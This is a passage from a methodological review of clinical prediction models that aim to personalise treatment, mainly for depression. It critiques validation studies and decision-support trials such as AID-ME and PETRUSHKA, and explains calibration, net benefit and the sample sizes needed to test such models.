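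So the study can't show whether the methods missed real variation or there was none. Either way, most of them divided patients in the training data into those who seemed to benefit from aspirin and those it seemed to harm, and this division disappeared in new patients. A hospital that acted on those predictions would have withheld an effective drug from people who needed it.

### Choosing between two treatments

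In *The Personalized Advantage Index*, DeRubeis, Cohen and colleagues (2014) proposed a method for choosing which treatment to offer a patient with depression. They predicted each patient's final score on the Hamilton depression scale twice, once for antidepressants and once for CBT, using models fitted without that patient's data. The index is the difference between the two predictions. For example, a patient with a predicted score of 9 on medication and 13 after CBT has a 4-point advantage on medication.

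Randomisation makes it possible to test the index without knowing anyone's missing outcome. By chance, some patients in a trial receive the treatment that the model would have chosen for them, and others receive the alternative. If the index works, the first group should end up less depressed. (The first group will also do better if one treatment is simply better for everyone, so the test is most informative when the two treatments work equally well on average.)

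The original trial had only 104 patients on medication and 50 in CBT. Huibers, Cohen and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Optimal Outcomes in Cognitive Therapy or Interpersonal Psychotherapy for Depressed Individuals*, applied the method to 134 patients in a trial of two psychotherapies. Neither study tested its model in a second trial.

In *Cross-trial prediction in psychotherapy*, Van Bronswijk, Bruijniks and colleagues (2021) used two Dutch trials that had both compared CBT with interpersonal psychotherapy, which focuses on relationships and life changes. They built an index in each trial and applied it to the other. The table gives the advantage of patients who received their indicated treatment, in standard deviations (d).

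| Test | Advantage (d) |
|---|---|
| Within the first trial (151 patients) | 0.57 |
| Within the second trial (200 patients) | 0.20 |
| Across trials, one in each direction | 0.16 and 0.27 |

Only the first result was statistically significant. Restricting the models to variables that both trials had recorded didn't help. The standard errors were about 0.15, so the cross-trial results are compatible with no advantage or a worthwhile one. Detecting an advantage of 0.2 reliably would take about 400 patients in each group, more than both trials had together. The index was also weak within the second trial, so differences between the trials can't fully explain the weak cross-trial results.

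*Prediction of individual patient outcomes to psychotherapy vs medication for major depression* reports a better result for CBT and two antidepressants, including successful prediction in an independent sample. But its predictors explained 67.7% of the variation in final severity on duloxetine and 32.1% on escitalopram. Such a wide gap looks more like overfitting than a real difference between the drugs.

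Larger samples are available in routine care. *Targeted Prescription of Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy Versus Person-Centered Counseling for Depression* (Delgadillo and Gonzalez Salas Duhne, University of Sheffield, 2019) used the records of 1,435 English patients who had received one of these two therapies. A model was trained on 1,085 of the patients and tested on the other 350. In the test group, 62.5% of patients who had received the therapy the model predicted would work better for them improved substantially, compared with 41.7% of those who had received the other therapy (p = 0.03).

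The difference is large, but these patients weren't randomised, so those who received the "wrong" therapy may have differed from the others in ways the records don't show. The test patients also came from the same source as the training patients.

#### Predictions that fit both treatments

Testing a model on people receiving a different treatment can show whether its predictions are specific to the treatment it was trained on. *Machine Learning Model for Response to Internet-Delivered CBT vs Antidepressant Medication* (2025) describes a model trained on people starting internet-based CBT to predict their change in depression over four weeks from 27 questionnaire and cognitive measures. It explained 18.8% of the variation in people held out from training, and 17.9% in 107 people taking antidepressants instead. The model mostly predicted who would improve regardless of treatment, and one of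 its main predictors was how depressed people were at the start.

About a quarter of the first group and a third of the second had received both kinds of treatment, so the researchers retrained the model on 181 people who had received only internet CBT. It then explained 19.3% of the variation with internet CBT and 10.8% with antidepressants alone. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model had become more specific. But chance could explain the difference, because only 71 people had taken antidepressants alone. The corresponding correlations are 0.44 and 0.33, and the second has a standard error of about 0.11. The two groups had also joined the study by different routes, without randomisation.

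Errors in predictions for the treatment a patient did not receive can go unnoticed. Barac, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Towards causal inference-based antidepressant selection with brain and blood biomarkers*, used a trial that first randomised patients to sertraline or placebo. After eight weeks, non-responders switched from placebo to sertraline or from sertraline to bupropion. The model classified 82% of the observed outcomes correctly, but that figure does not cover its predictions of how patients would have done on the alternative.

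Some of those predictions are hard to believe. For patients who had not responded to placebo and then did not remit on sertraline, the model predicted an average 83% chance of remission if they had stayed on placebo. This is probably because only placebo responders stayed on placebo in the second stage, and most of them remitted. The model learned from these responders how well people do on placebo, then applied that to patients for whom placebo had already failed. Barac and colleagues say that predictions for treatments patients did not take still need prospective studies.

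### A ranking that carried over but did not help

Schefft, Stuke and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, ran one of the few tests in psychiatry of a model that predicts treatment benefit on separate trials. They trained an elastic net on 923 people from two trials of an internet programme, using 12 predictors and their interactions with treatment. They then applied it unchanged to three other trials of similar programmes. The outcome was improvement on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

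The researchers divided each trial's participants into quarters by predicted benefit. The observed benefit in each quarter is the average improvement with the programme minus the average without it.

| Trial | Participants | Extra benefit in the top quarter compared with the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Preiss and colleagues | 132 | 1.2 points (−2.5 to 4.9) |
| Moritz and colleagues | 170 | 2.3 points (−2.2 to 6.9) |
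| Krämer and colleagues | 364 | 4.4 points (0.1 to 8.6) |

Patients ranked in the top quarter benefited more in all three trials, though only the largest trial had a confidence interval that excluded zero. If the ranking had no predictive value, the top quarter would benefit more in all three trials one time in eight. Weighting the trials by their precision gives an average difference of 2.5 points, with a standard error of 1.2. Together, these results are modest evidence that the ranking works in new groups of patients.

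Initial severity accounted for nearly all of the ranking. Each extra point on the starting PHQ-9 score added about 0.16 points of benefit. The same pattern would appear in any trial where the programme reduced everyone's symptoms by a similar proportion.

The size of the benefit transferred less well. The model never predicted more than 4.5 points, but the average benefit in Krämer and colleagues' trial was probably about 10. (The article assigns the figure of 10.4 points to the development trials. That conflicts with its own statement that Krämer and colleagues' trial had the larger effect.)

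Schefft and colleagues then checked what would happen if a clinic withheld the programme from the quarter of patients with the lowest predicted benefit. Average outcomes would have been the same as if everyone had been treated, or 0.25 to 2 points worse. Even the bottom quarter had improved by 1.2 to 8.5 points more than the control group. A correct ranking can help decide whether to treat someone only if some patients gain too little to justify the treatment. It could still help a clinic with a waiting list decide whom to treat first, but this matters less for an internet programme, which can take on many people at once.

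### Where predicted differences in benefit held up

The PATH statement, guidance that an expert panel published in 2020, distinguishes two ways to predict who benefits from a treatment. Effect modelling, which all the studies above used, looks for characteristics that change the treatment's effect. Risk modelling predicts only how likely the bad outcome is, then compares treated and untreated patients at each level of risk. The panel recommends risk modelling whenever a trial shows an overall benefit, and effect modelling mainly when there is already good reason to suspect that particular characteristics change the effect.

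Risk modelling works because patients at higher risk usually have more to gain. Steyerberg, Kent and van Klaveren, in an abstract for *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020*, reanalysed a trial of two clot-dissolving drugs in 30,510 people with heart attacks. Mortality was 6.3% with one drug and 7.3% with the other, an odds ratio of 0.85. If this ratio is the same for everyone, the better drug lowers a 2% risk of death to 1.7% and a 20% risk to 17.6%. A patient at 20% risk therefore gains eight times as much as one at 2%, even though the model contains no interaction with treatment. These predictions depend on good calibration, because a model that estimates risks at twice their true level in a new hospital also roughly doubles the predicted benefits.

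Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that cited the statement and used one or both approaches.

| | Risk modelling | Effect modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Claimed that the effect varied | 23 | 31 |
| Claims that the reviewers judged credible | 20 (87%) | 10 (32%) |

Only ten of the 41 effect models had been tested on independent patients. The reviewers gave these tests great weight, and nine of the ten credible effect models had passed one. The high number of passes is encouraging, but researchers may be less likely to publish failed tests. The review also describes two teams that applied causal forests to the same blood pressure trials, only one of which found that the effect varied.

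Some of the successes are substantial. One model divided patients on ventilators by whether they would do better with a higher or a lower oxygen target. Earlier trials had found no average difference between the targets. In a second trial, the target's effect on survival differed between the model's groups (p = 0.02), and about a third of patients did better with the lower target. Another model, built on six trials of steroids for pneumonia and tested on two more, relied mainly on C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. Nearly half of the patients had low levels and no predicted benefit. Because steroids suppress inflammation, this predictor is clearly linked to how the treatment works, unlike most predictors in the depression models.

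The strongest example comes from prostate cancer. Adding hormone therapy to radiotherapy helps some men, but it can cause hot flushes, fatigue and loss of sexual function. *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (Spratt et al., 2023) trained a model on images of biopsy tissue and clinical data from four randomised trials, then tested it without further changes on 1,594 men from a fifth. That trial had compared radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy plus four months of hormone therapy. The men were followed for about 15 years to see whose cancer spread to distant parts of the body.

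| Model's prediction | Men | Hazard ratio with hormone therapy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Will benefit | 543 | 0.34 (0.19–0.63) |
| Will not benefit | 1,051 | 0.92 (0.59–1.43) |

A hazard ratio of 0.34 means that, at any given time, the cancer was about a third as likely to spread in men on hormone therapy as in men without it. A significant effect in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the effects differ, so the researchers also tested for an interaction by comparing the two ratios directly. The natural logarithms of the ratios are −1.08 and −0.08, a difference of 1.00 with a standard error of about 0.38. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred (p = 0.01).

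Unlike the aspirin and depression models, this one identified a group with a large benefit and another with little or none, in a randomised trial that was not used to train it. But "will not benefit" is too strong for the second group, because its confidence interval includes a 41% reduction in risk. A man who skips hormone therapy because of the prediction might miss a benefit. The test also used only one trial, run by the same American research network as the four training trials. That trial enrolled men in the 1990s and used lower doses of radiation than hospitals give today, so the benefit of adding hormone therapy may now be different in both groups.

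## Trials of care guided by predictions

A model that correctly ranks patients by how much they would benefit from a treatment can help them only if someone acts on its predictions. To test whether patients do better, researchers randomly assign them to care in which clinicians see the predictions or care in which clinicians don't, then compare the two groups' outcomes.

### What decides the result

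The gain in a trial of prediction-guided care is roughly the product of three numbers: how often the model recommends something other than what the clinician would have chosen, how often the clinician then follows it, and how much better those patients do as a result. Suppose these are 25%, 80% and a 10-point rise in the percentage of patients who remit. The remission rate in the whole group then rises by 0.25 × 0.80 × 10 = 2 percentage points. If half of patients remit under usual care, a trial would need nearly 20,000 patients to detect that difference reliably.

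An accurate model doesn't help patients if clinicians ignore its advice, if they would have reached the same conclusion without it, or if it correctly predicts that a drug will fail but no other drug would work better. For example, clinicians already know that a patient who has been ill for 20 years has a poor outlook. A modestly accurate model can help if usual care starts almost everyone on the same treatment and many of them would do better on another.

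*Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* (Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues, 2023) summarises four studies that, like those of the Personalized Advantage Index, used records of past patients to compare those who did and didn't receive the therapy a model would have recommended. Patients who received the recommended therapy did better by 0.40 and 0.47 standard deviations in two studies that tested the model on its own training patients, but by only 0.09 in held-out patients and 0.21 in an independent sample. In the last two studies, the advantage was clear only among patients for whom the model strongly recommended one therapy (0.33 and 0.38). Many patients would therefore probably do about as well with either therapy.

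Whom the researchers randomise also matters. If they randomise patients, one doctor may treat people in both groups and apply lessons from the model to all of them, which makes the benefit look smaller. Randomising clinicians or whole clinics prevents this, but clinicians then know their group before they recruit anyone, and those with a new tool may recruit more patients or different kinds of patients.

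### Four trials in mental health care

*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that assigns patients in England to brief or intensive therapy. *Prospective evaluation of a clinical decision support system in psychological therapy* (Schwartz, Deisenhofer and colleagues, 2021) studied a model that advises therapists at a university clinic in Trier, Germany.

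The other two trials concern antidepressants. *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Canada and the United States. *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, March 2026) reports a trial of a tool called PETRUSHKA in Brazil, Canada and the UK.

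| Trial | Size | What the model advised | Main result, with model against without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delgadillo and colleagues | 30 clinicians, 951 patients | Brief or intensive therapy | Recovered from depression: 52.3% against 45.1% (odds ratio 1.40, 95% confidence interval 1.04–1.87) |
| Schwartz and colleagues | 538 pairs of patient and therapist | Strategy for the first ten sessions, then warnings | No overall effect of feedback |
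| Benrimoh and colleagues | 47 clinicians, 74 patients | Chance of remission on each of ten drug treatments | In remission: 28.6% against 0% (p = 0.01) |
| Cipriani and colleagues | 540 patients | Shortlist of three antidepressants | Stopped the drug within eight weeks: 17% against 27% (relative risk 0.62, 0.44–0.88) |

Three of the four trials favour the model, but in each of them the model's group also received something else that the control group didn't.

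### Better matching or more therapy

English psychological therapy services normally use stepped care. Most patients start with a low-intensity treatment, such as guided self-help in up to eight half-hour sessions. Those who are still unwell can move on to high-intensity therapy, with up to 20 one-hour sessions. Delgadillo and colleagues' model used symptoms, daily functioning, personality traits, employment, and race and ethnicity to predict each patient's chance of full remission. It classed the 24% with the poorest outlook as "complex", and the recommendation for them was to start high-intensity therapy at once.

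Clinicians who saw the model's recommendation followed it for 89.7% of patients. In the control group, where clinicians never saw the recommendation, their decisions agreed with it 63.3% of the time. About 31% of patients in each group dropped out of treatment. Care guided by the model cost about £105 more per patient.

The lower confidence limit of the odds ratio is 1.04, just above the value of 1 that would mean no effect. The researchers randomised clinicians but analysed patients as if they were independent, after finding no significant similarity in outcomes between patients of the same clinician (p = 0.11). If differences between clinicians accounted for just 2% of the variation in outcomes, the standard error would be nearly a quarter larger and the result would no longer be significant. The similarity should be weak, though, because the clinicians who assessed the patients did not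 treat them.

In the model's group, 56.9% of patients received high-intensity therapy, compared with 29.1% in the control group. Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that the extra therapy, rather than a better choice of who got it, may explain the gain. Several of their figures support this explanation.

The odds ratio was 1.28 (0.70–2.35) for complex patients, who were expected to benefit most, and 1.50 (1.07–2.09) for everyone else. Of the 286 patients in the model's group who went straight to high-intensity therapy, at least 126 were not complex. The software also applied fixed rules from national guidelines, which require no prediction. Under these rules, for example, people with post-traumatic stress disorder go directly to high-intensity therapy.

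The control group also allows a check on the model, because nobody there acted on its classifications. Among patients with depression in that group, 33.8% of those classified as complex recovered, compared with 48.3% of the others. As a prediction of recovery, the classification has a balanced accuracy of 55%, not much better than chance. If the trial's effect is real, the change in care may have helped patients even though the model was weak. A third group, in which the same number of patients started high-intensity therapy without being chosen by the model, could have shown whether the model contributed to the effect.

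Timing may also have contributed to the result. The researchers measured outcomes at each patient's last session, and patients in the model group had more sessions (7.1 on average, against 5.8), so they also had longer to recover on their own. All four services belonged to one national programme and about 95% of the patients were White, so the trial can't show how well the system would work in a very different population.

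### Advice that therapists were free to ignore

The Trier Treatment Navigator compares each new patient with the most similar people among 1,234 whom the Trier clinic treated earlier. It calculates whether those people improved more when therapists focused on solving problems, building motivation, or a mix of both, and recommends a strategy for the first ten sessions. Later it warns the therapist if the patient is doing worse than expected.

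In the trial, 335 patient-therapist pairs had access to the system and 203 did not. The same therapists treated patients in both groups, so neither group had better therapists. However, therapists could also use what they learned from the system with control patients.

In a randomised trial, Schwartz and colleagues found no overall effect of feedback. Patients did better by about 0.3 standard deviations when their therapists followed the recommended strategy, but this difference does not show what effect the system would have if every therapist followed it. The therapists decided for themselves whether to follow the advice, so the comparison is no better than one from ordinary clinical records. Some may have dropped the recommended strategy because the patient was already getting worse, and those who followed it may have been more diligent in other ways.

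The trial's failure to find an overall effect isn't strong evidence against the system either. According to Lutz and colleagues, meta-analyses estimate that regularly measuring symptoms and reporting them to the therapist improves outcomes by 0.14 to 0.15 standard deviations. With 538 patients, the standard error is about 0.09, so the trial would probably have missed an effect of that size.

That benefit requires no model for choosing treatments, so it is a useful comparison for systems that use one. Lutz and colleagues also cite an English trial with 2,233 participants in which progress feedback led to reliable improvement in eight more patients per hundred. Delgadillo and colleagues' system led to about seven more recoveries per hundred, although recovery is harder to reach than reliable improvement.

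### Choosing an antidepressant

The AID-ME trial controlled for extra measurement better than the other trials. All patients filled in the same questionnaires, and clinicians in both groups saw the answers and were trained in the treatment guidelines. Only one group's clinicians also had software that used the answers to give step-by-step guideline advice and, for the first choice of drug, predictions from a neural network trained on 9,042 patients from 21 studies. Neither the patients nor the people who rated their symptoms knew which group each patient was in.

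The trial ran out of money after 74 patients, 53 in the model's group and 21 in the control group. In the model's group, 68% completed the 12 weeks, compared with 86% in the control group. Among the 61 patients with a follow-up rating, 12 of 42 in the model's group and none of 19 in the control group were in remission. The difference of 29 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 44 points. Benrimoh and colleagues say they would have expected about 10% of the control patients to remit. If two of the 19 had done so, the p-value would have been about 0.19 instead of 0.01.

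Even if the software helped, its predictions may have contributed little. At the first visit, 67% of clinicians opened the predictions, compared with 7% at the second and almost none after that, partly because the system offered predictions only for the initial choice of drug. Between 47% and 80% of clinicians opened the guideline advice at each visit. The model also tended to rank escitalopram first, and a clinic could recommend that drug to most patients without using a model. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which part of the software worked. Several of them were employees or shareholders of the company that makes it.

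The AID-ME patients differed from the participants in a typical drug trial. They came from psychiatric clinics at universities and veterans' hospitals, most had recurrent depression, and many had other psychiatric conditions. These differences could have made the study a demanding test of how well the model works in new groups of patients, but 42 patients spread over many drugs are far too few to check whether the predicted probabilities were right.

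The PETRUSHKA tool ranks antidepressants by their predicted effectiveness and tolerability for each patient, then adjusts the ranking based on which side effects the patient most wants to avoid. Patients treated using the tool were clearly more likely to stay on their drug for eight weeks than those in the comparison group, and fewer stopped because of side effects (9% versus 16%).

The evidence on symptoms is weaker. Depression scores did not differ between the groups at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, patients in the model's group rated themselves 1.9 points lower on the 27-point PHQ-9 (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 3.1), but only 258 of the 540 patients supplied a score, and they all knew which kind of care they had received. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that the groups also differed in quality of life at 24 weeks,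 but not on the trial's remaining secondary measures, which included depression ratings by observers.

At least three things could have kept patients on their drugs. The first is the prediction. The second is the conversation between clinician and patient as they go through the tool together, which takes three minutes according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool personalises antidepressant treatment* (2026). Patients who have had a say in the choice may be more willing to keep taking the drug. The third is the difference in the drugs prescribed. Patients with the tool mostly got mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine, while those in usual care more often got sertraline, citalopram or fluoxetine. If the first three drugs suit most people better, choosing from the same short list for everyone would work as well as personalising the list.

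In the HCPLive interview *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani acknowledged that the trial can't separate the effects of better matching from those of shared decision-making. One solution he mentioned is a factorial trial, which would randomise patients twice, once to have predictions or not and once to be asked about their preferences or not.

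In a newsletter, the psychiatrist David Gratzer (2026) quotes the researchers as saying they did not use a double-blind design because a sham tool would have given random recommendations, which could have harmed people. A comparison tool could instead rank the drugs by their average results in earlier trials and still include questions about side effects. That would be safe and would show what the personal prediction adds.

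The trial's best-known subgroup finding rests on too few patients to deserve the attention it has received. The tool reduced discontinuation in primary care but not among patients of psychiatrists, and commentators have attributed this to psychiatrists' greater experience with antidepressants. Subtracting the primary care figures from the totals leaves only 33 patients under psychiatrists, a group too small to show whether the tool had an effect. Five of 15 stopped their drug with the tool and three of 18 without it.

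*Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility* describes the data behind PETRUSHKA, which come from 130 randomised trials with over 40,000 participants and the records of more than 25 million primary care patients in England. Brazilian primary care is therefore a new setting for at least part of the model. But a lower rate of discontinuation across three countries doesn't show that the predictions were accurate in Brazil, because asking people about side effects could help in any country. In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Persistence*, Cipriani calls prediction for people unlike those in the original data "the big challenge".

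### What happens after a model goes into use

A model that helped in a trial can later become less accurate even if no one changes it, which is called performance drift. This can happen when the clinic starts to accept different patients, switches to a new questionnaire or offers a new treatment. For example, the Stockholm internet clinic's predictions became too optimistic when the clinic started to take more severe cases. Comparing predictions with recent outcomes will usually reveal the drift.

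But the comparison becomes misleading once clinicians act on the predictions. Suppose a model flags 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients as likely to do badly. It correctly predicts that 30% of the flagged patients and 60% of the others would recover on the standard therapy. The clinic gives the flagged patients a more intensive therapy, and 50% of them recover.

| | Flagged patients who recover | Others who recover | AUC of the flag |
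|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on the flag | 60 of 200 | 480 of 800 | 0.60 |
| Flagged patients get intensive therapy | 100 of 200 | 480 of 800 | 0.53 |

The model correctly predicted what would have happened under the standard therapy, and using its predictions helped 40 more people recover. But its AUC has dropped almost to chance, and its predictions for the flagged patients now look far too pessimistic. If the clinic retrains the model on these results without recording who got the intensive therapy, the new model will predict that such patients do nearly as well as the rest. It will flag fewer of them, and those it no longer flags will get the standard therapy, so their recovery rate will fall back to 30%.

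A warning from the Trier system, which the clinic's therapists use in routine care, could look like a false alarm if the therapist changes the treatment in response and the patient recovers. *Why do patients go off track?* explains that the system calculates a limit for each patient's symptoms at every session from the sixth to the thirtieth, using the records of similar patients whose treatment succeeded. When a patient's symptoms exceed the limit, the therapist gets a warning, along with worksheets and other help for the likely cause.

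Adding that patient to the archive would also count a near-failure as an ordinary success. This could raise the limit for similar patients, who would then have to get worse before anyone was warned. Both published accounts of the system describe the same archive of 1,234 patients. A fixed archive avoids that problem but gradually becomes outdated as the clinic changes. Lutz and colleagues don't report how the system's accuracy has changed over time.

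A clinic can keep measuring a model's accuracy in patients whose care it hasn't influenced by withholding the predictions for a small random group, as the English trial did for its control group. This is slow, and hard to justify if the model has been shown to help. A clinic that treats 500 people a year and withholds predictions for one in ten would have only 50 such patients after a year, too few to measure accuracy precisely. Halving the standard error would take four years, and the clinic may have changed again by then.

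## How to test a model on new patients

Many of the external tests described so far did not answer their main question because they had too few patients or measured only how well the model ranked them. Most of the work in a good test comes before anyone calculates the model's accuracy.

### Preparing the test

The researchers first freeze the model by fixing everything that turns a patient's record into a probability, including the weights, the scaling of the predictors and the method for filling in missing values. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, rule out refitting the weights to the new patients at this stage. Refitting would produce another model, which would need its own test.

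Outsiders often can't test a published model at all. *External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia* tested only 24 of 131 existing models for this dangerous complication of pregnancy, because many papers described their models poorly and the available datasets lacked some of the predictors.

The next step is to define the patients and the decision. Suppose a clinic wants to offer a demanding 12-week treatment only to people whose predicted probability of response is at least 40%. The test needs patients like the clinic's who all received this treatment, predictors that the clinic would know before treatment, and a measure of response at 12 weeks. Riley and colleagues recommend discussing the threshold with clinicians and patients and choosing it before the analysis.

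The most convenient datasets are often too narrow. UK Biobank, a large British health study, enrolled only people aged 40 to 69, so it can't show how well a model works in younger adults. Trial data can have the same problem. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 cardiovascular models on trial data. The median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the trials. Adjusting for differences between the development and trial patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the drop was because the trial patients were more alike.

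Before measuring accuracy, researchers compare the new dataset with the original one. In *Challenges of Generalizing Machine Learning Models in Healthcare*, Kessler, Dewitz and colleagues did this only after a model had failed. The model, which predicted readmission to intensive care, was trained on American records and did little better than guessing at a German hospital. The two datasets differed significantly in age, height, weight and vital signs, and the researchers suggest that such differences limited the model's performance. But the American patients had an average age of 62 and an average recorded height of 139 cm, which is implausible and probably reflects recording errors, such as missing heights entered as zero. Comparing the datasets before the test would have given the researchers a chance to correct such errors.

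Two hospitals may also record different things under the same name. Van Calster and colleagues report that in a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormone therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted. Researchers also need to check whether hospitals define response the same way. A model trained on rough measurements can even become less accurate when new patients are measured more carefully.

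### Calibration intercept, slope and plot

To check calibration, researchers fit a small logistic regression to the new patients. Its only predictor is the log-odds that the frozen model gave each patient:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × (predicted log-odds)

Here p is the actual probability of response. If the model is well calibrated, α is 0 and β is 1. The calibration slope, β, shows whether the predictions are spread out correctly. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, usually because of overfitting. With a slope of 0.5 and an α of 0, 67% of patients with a predicted probability of 80% respond, as do 33% of those with a predicted probability of 20%.

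The calibration intercept is the value of α when researchers fix the slope at 1. It is negative if the model predicts too many responses and positive if it predicts too few. The ratio of observed to expected responses (O/E) measures the same kind of error and is easier to read.

Two examples from Riley and colleagues show why a test needs both measures. A model that predicted death after a heart attack had an O/E of 1.01 in 38,642 new patients, so its average prediction was almost exactly right, but its slope was 0.72. A model that predicted the return of breast cancer had a slope of 1.10, close to ideal, but an O/E of 1.27, so about a quarter more patients relapsed than it predicted.

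A calibration plot shows which predicted probabilities are too high or too low. It plots observed frequencies against predicted probabilities, with a smooth curve through the data. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the curve follows the diagonal. The heart attack model's curve followed the diagonal up to a predicted risk of about 15%, but above 30% the observed risk was 5 to 30 percentage points lower than predicted.

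Many papers plot ten groups of patients instead of a curve. In the heart attack data, nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20%, and the tenth averaged about 40%. The plot would not have shown the largest errors, which were at even higher risks.

The AUC can't reveal any of these problems. Van Calster and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, a model for death after heart surgery, which researchers tested on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline. But predicted mortality was 1.4 times the observed rate at the start (5.6% against 4.1%) and 2.7 times at the end (7.6% against 2.8%).

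### Net benefit

Neither the AUC nor calibration shows whether acting on the predictions would do more good than harm. Net benefit combines the two kinds of result in one figure:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives (patients above the threshold who respond), FP is the number of false positives (patients above it who don't), n is the total number of patients and t is the threshold. The factor t/(1 − t) is the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive. A clinic with a threshold of a 40% chance of response accepts, at that threshold, six failures for every four successes, so each failure counts two thirds as much as a success.

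Suppose the clinic tests its model on 1,000 patients, of whom 340 respond to treatment. The model puts 350 patients above the threshold, of whom 200 respond and 150 don't.

- Following the model: 0.200 − 0.150 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.10
- Treating everyone: 0.340 − 0.660 × 0.4/0.6 = −0.10
- Treating no one: 0

The model's 0.10 is worth as much as finding 100 responders per 1,000 patients without treating anyone in vain.

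The answer depends on the threshold, so researchers plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit across a range of thresholds. If the clinic's model is well calibrated and its scores follow the normal curves assumed in the theory section, its net benefit at a threshold of 20% is about 0.20. Treating everyone gives 0.175, so the model adds little. At 10% it adds almost nothing, because nearly every patient is above the threshold.

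Poor calibration matters less if it affects only patients far from the threshold. At every threshold, the heart attack model did better than treating everyone, despite its calibration slope of 0.72, because its largest errors were for patients whom doctors would regard as high-risk anyway. At thresholds below 38%, the breast cancer model was no better than treating everyone.

Coutts and colleagues found that their model for established schizophrenia was useful at thresholds between 50% and 90% for the risk of not remitting. Their first-episode model was useful only between 30% and 40%. A clinic that changed treatment at a 35% risk would accept changing it unnecessarily for 65 patients to help 35, which would be hard to justify for a drug with side effects as serious as clozapine's.

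The next table compares three hypothetical models in the clinic's patients, again assuming normal curves.

| Policy at a threshold of 40% | AUC | Average prediction | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking, good calibration | 0.75 | 34% | 0.10 |
| Good ranking, log-odds all too high by 1 | 0.75 | 54% | 0.03 |
| Poor ranking, good calibration | 0.55 | 34% | 0.002 |
| Treat everyone | | | −0.10 |
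| Treat no one | | | 0 |

If many responders would have improved without treatment, the clinic needs a model of treatment effects instead, and a measure such as the c-for-benefit.

### How many patients the test needs

A common rule of thumb is to test a model on at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that simulations designed for the particular model were more reliable for choosing the sample size.

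In *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021) replaced the simulations with formulas. Researchers choose the widest 95% confidence interval they can accept for each measure, calculate how many patients are needed to achieve it, and use the largest of these numbers.

For the clinic's test, assume that 34% of patients respond and that the model is well calibrated with an AUC of 0.75. The formula for O/E is

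n = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

where φ is the response rate and SE is the standard error of the logarithm of O/E. If the clinic wants to estimate the response rate to within about 5 percentage points, the upper limit for O/E is 39/34 = 1.147. The logarithm of 1.147 is 0.137, and dividing by 1.96 gives an SE of 0.07. The test therefore needs 0.66/(0.34 × 0.07²) = 397 patients.

The formula for the slope requires the full distribution of predictions and a computer. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, offer a shortcut that assumes normal curves with equal spread. It can be written in terms of d, the separation between responders and non-responders in standard deviations, which is 0.95 for an AUC of 0.75:

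n = [1/(φ(1 − φ)d²) + 2] / SE²

An interval from 0.85 to 1.15 requires a standard error of 0.0765, and therefore [1/(0.34 × 0.66 × 0.91) + 2]/0.0765² = 1,179 patients.

Riley and colleagues' other two formulas give the remaining rows of the table. Standardised net benefit is net benefit divided by the response rate, so its maximum is 1.

| Measure | Expected value | Acceptable 95% interval | Patients needed |
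|---|---|---|---|
| O/E | 1 | 0.87–1.15 | 397 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.85–1.15 | 1,179 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.70–0.80 | 406 |
| Standardised net benefit | 0.29 | 0.19–0.39 | 594 |

The clinic therefore needs about 1,200 patients, of whom about 400 will respond. In Pavlou and colleagues' simulations with a 30% outcome rate, the shortcut was about 2% too low at an AUC of 0.72 and 10% too low at 0.80. A sample of 1,200 is also enough to estimate the sensitivity of 59% to within five percentage points, which requires about 1,100 patients according to a formula in Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*.

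If the clinic followed the rule of thumb and included 100 responders, it would have 294 patients, and the interval for the slope would run from 0.70 to 1.30. A badly overfitted model could pass such a test. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each with 100 patients. At a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from about 60% to 100% across the tests. They calculated that a proper test would need 949 patients, again to estimate the slope precisely enough.

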